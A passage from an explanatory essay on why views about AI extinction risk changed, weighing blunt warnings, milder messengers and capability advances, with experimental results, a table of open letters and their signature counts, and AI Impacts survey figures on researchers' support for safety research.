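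The exception was in the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such fall. Overall, this is good evidence that readers who start to worry about extinction don't stop worrying about bias. The critics could reply that people can worry about both, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. A survey of readers can't show whether extinction takes up too much of either.

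Changing a belief is also easier than getting someone to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for campaign groups, and they too studied the public. Their claim is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since a headline can shift someone's views by a quarter of a point without leading them to protest.

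### Three explanations of the shift

Researchers may have changed their minds because blunt warnings worked, because milder messengers did, or because AI systems became more capable and then misbehaved.

Some researchers, including Looks, say that blunt warnings worked. But in 2023 Altman argued that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, writing that he had got many people interested in it and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A warning can convince people that a technology is extremely powerful without convincing them not to build it.

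If milder messengers were more persuasive, opinion should have moved after respected researchers took up the subject, and other researchers should prefer their versions of the warnings. The pilot study and the reception of Russell's text fit this. The open letters seem to fit it too, but the number of signatures is poor evidence of persuasion, as the table shows.

| Statement | How it described the danger | What it asked for | Signatures | Who could sign |
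|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | "potential pitfalls" | More safety research | 11,251 | Anyone |
| March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation | A six-month pause | More than 30,000 | Anyone |
| May 2023 | "risk of extinction" | Making the risk a global priority | Several hundred | Scientists and public figures |
| October 2025 | Extinction, among other dangers | A ban on superintelligence, with conditions | More than 50,000 | Anyone |
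| July 2026 | Progress beyond human control | Tools for slowing down | 1,324 | Employees of frontier companies |

The number of signatures on a letter depends mostly on who could sign it and how famous it became. Even within one group, a mild letter gets more signatures than a strong one. Suppose 100 engineers would support more research, 40 of them would also support a pause, and 10 would support a ban. Letters asking for each of these would get 100, 40 and 10 signatures, even though the engineers' views stayed the same.

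If people changed their minds because of the systems themselves, opinion should have moved after large advances or accidents, regardless of who was giving warnings. Selman attributes the change in the five years after his panel mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work after more than 50 years. Altman's reaction to the attack on Hugging Face also fits this explanation. But LeCun has watched the same progress as Hinton and remains unworried about the danger, so progress alone does not determine what an expert concludes.

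Surveys allow a rough check on all three. In 2016 AI Impacts found that 49 per cent of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. A similar survey in 2019 found 68 per cent, and AI Impacts found 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which suggests that the milder messengers, who were most active in those years, had more influence. But rapid progress in the same period, such as a DeepMind program beating the world's best Go players, may also have contributed, and "safety research" in these surveys includes making ordinary software reliable.

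The same figures count against the fear that warnings alienate researchers. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey in the autumn, after the TIME article, the call for a pause and the statement about extinction. If those had turned many researchers against safety, the share in favor of it should have fallen, but it did not. ChatGPT may have raised support while the warnings lowered it, but anyone who believes this needs evidence that the warnings had that effect.

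Researchers' private estimates of the danger moved even less. In 2016, the year Etzioni announced that the experts saw no threat, the median survey respondent already gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was still 5 per cent in 2023, though the question had changed somewhat. Some of the apparent change in belief may therefore be a change in what researchers felt able to say in public. A respected colleague who speaks first can make others feel able to speak, even without offering new information.

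The explanations are also hard to separate because each depends on the others. A smoker who ignored his doctor's warning may be frightened when he coughs up blood, but partly because she had told him what it would mean. Similarly, the 2009 panel might simply have been delighted by machines that could see and hear if nobody had ever argued that capable machines could be dangerous. The milder messengers had also learned from others. Tallinn, who later helped found the organisation that held the Puerto Rico conference, said the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

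Even one person's change of mind can fit all three explanations. Hinton had known the argument about superintelligence for years. In 2023 he said he used to think superintelligence was 30 to 50 years away or more, but the latest language models had changed his mind. He then left Google and warned the public about extinction nearly as bluntly as Yudkowsky, and his warning got the attention of people who had never listened to Yudkowsky.
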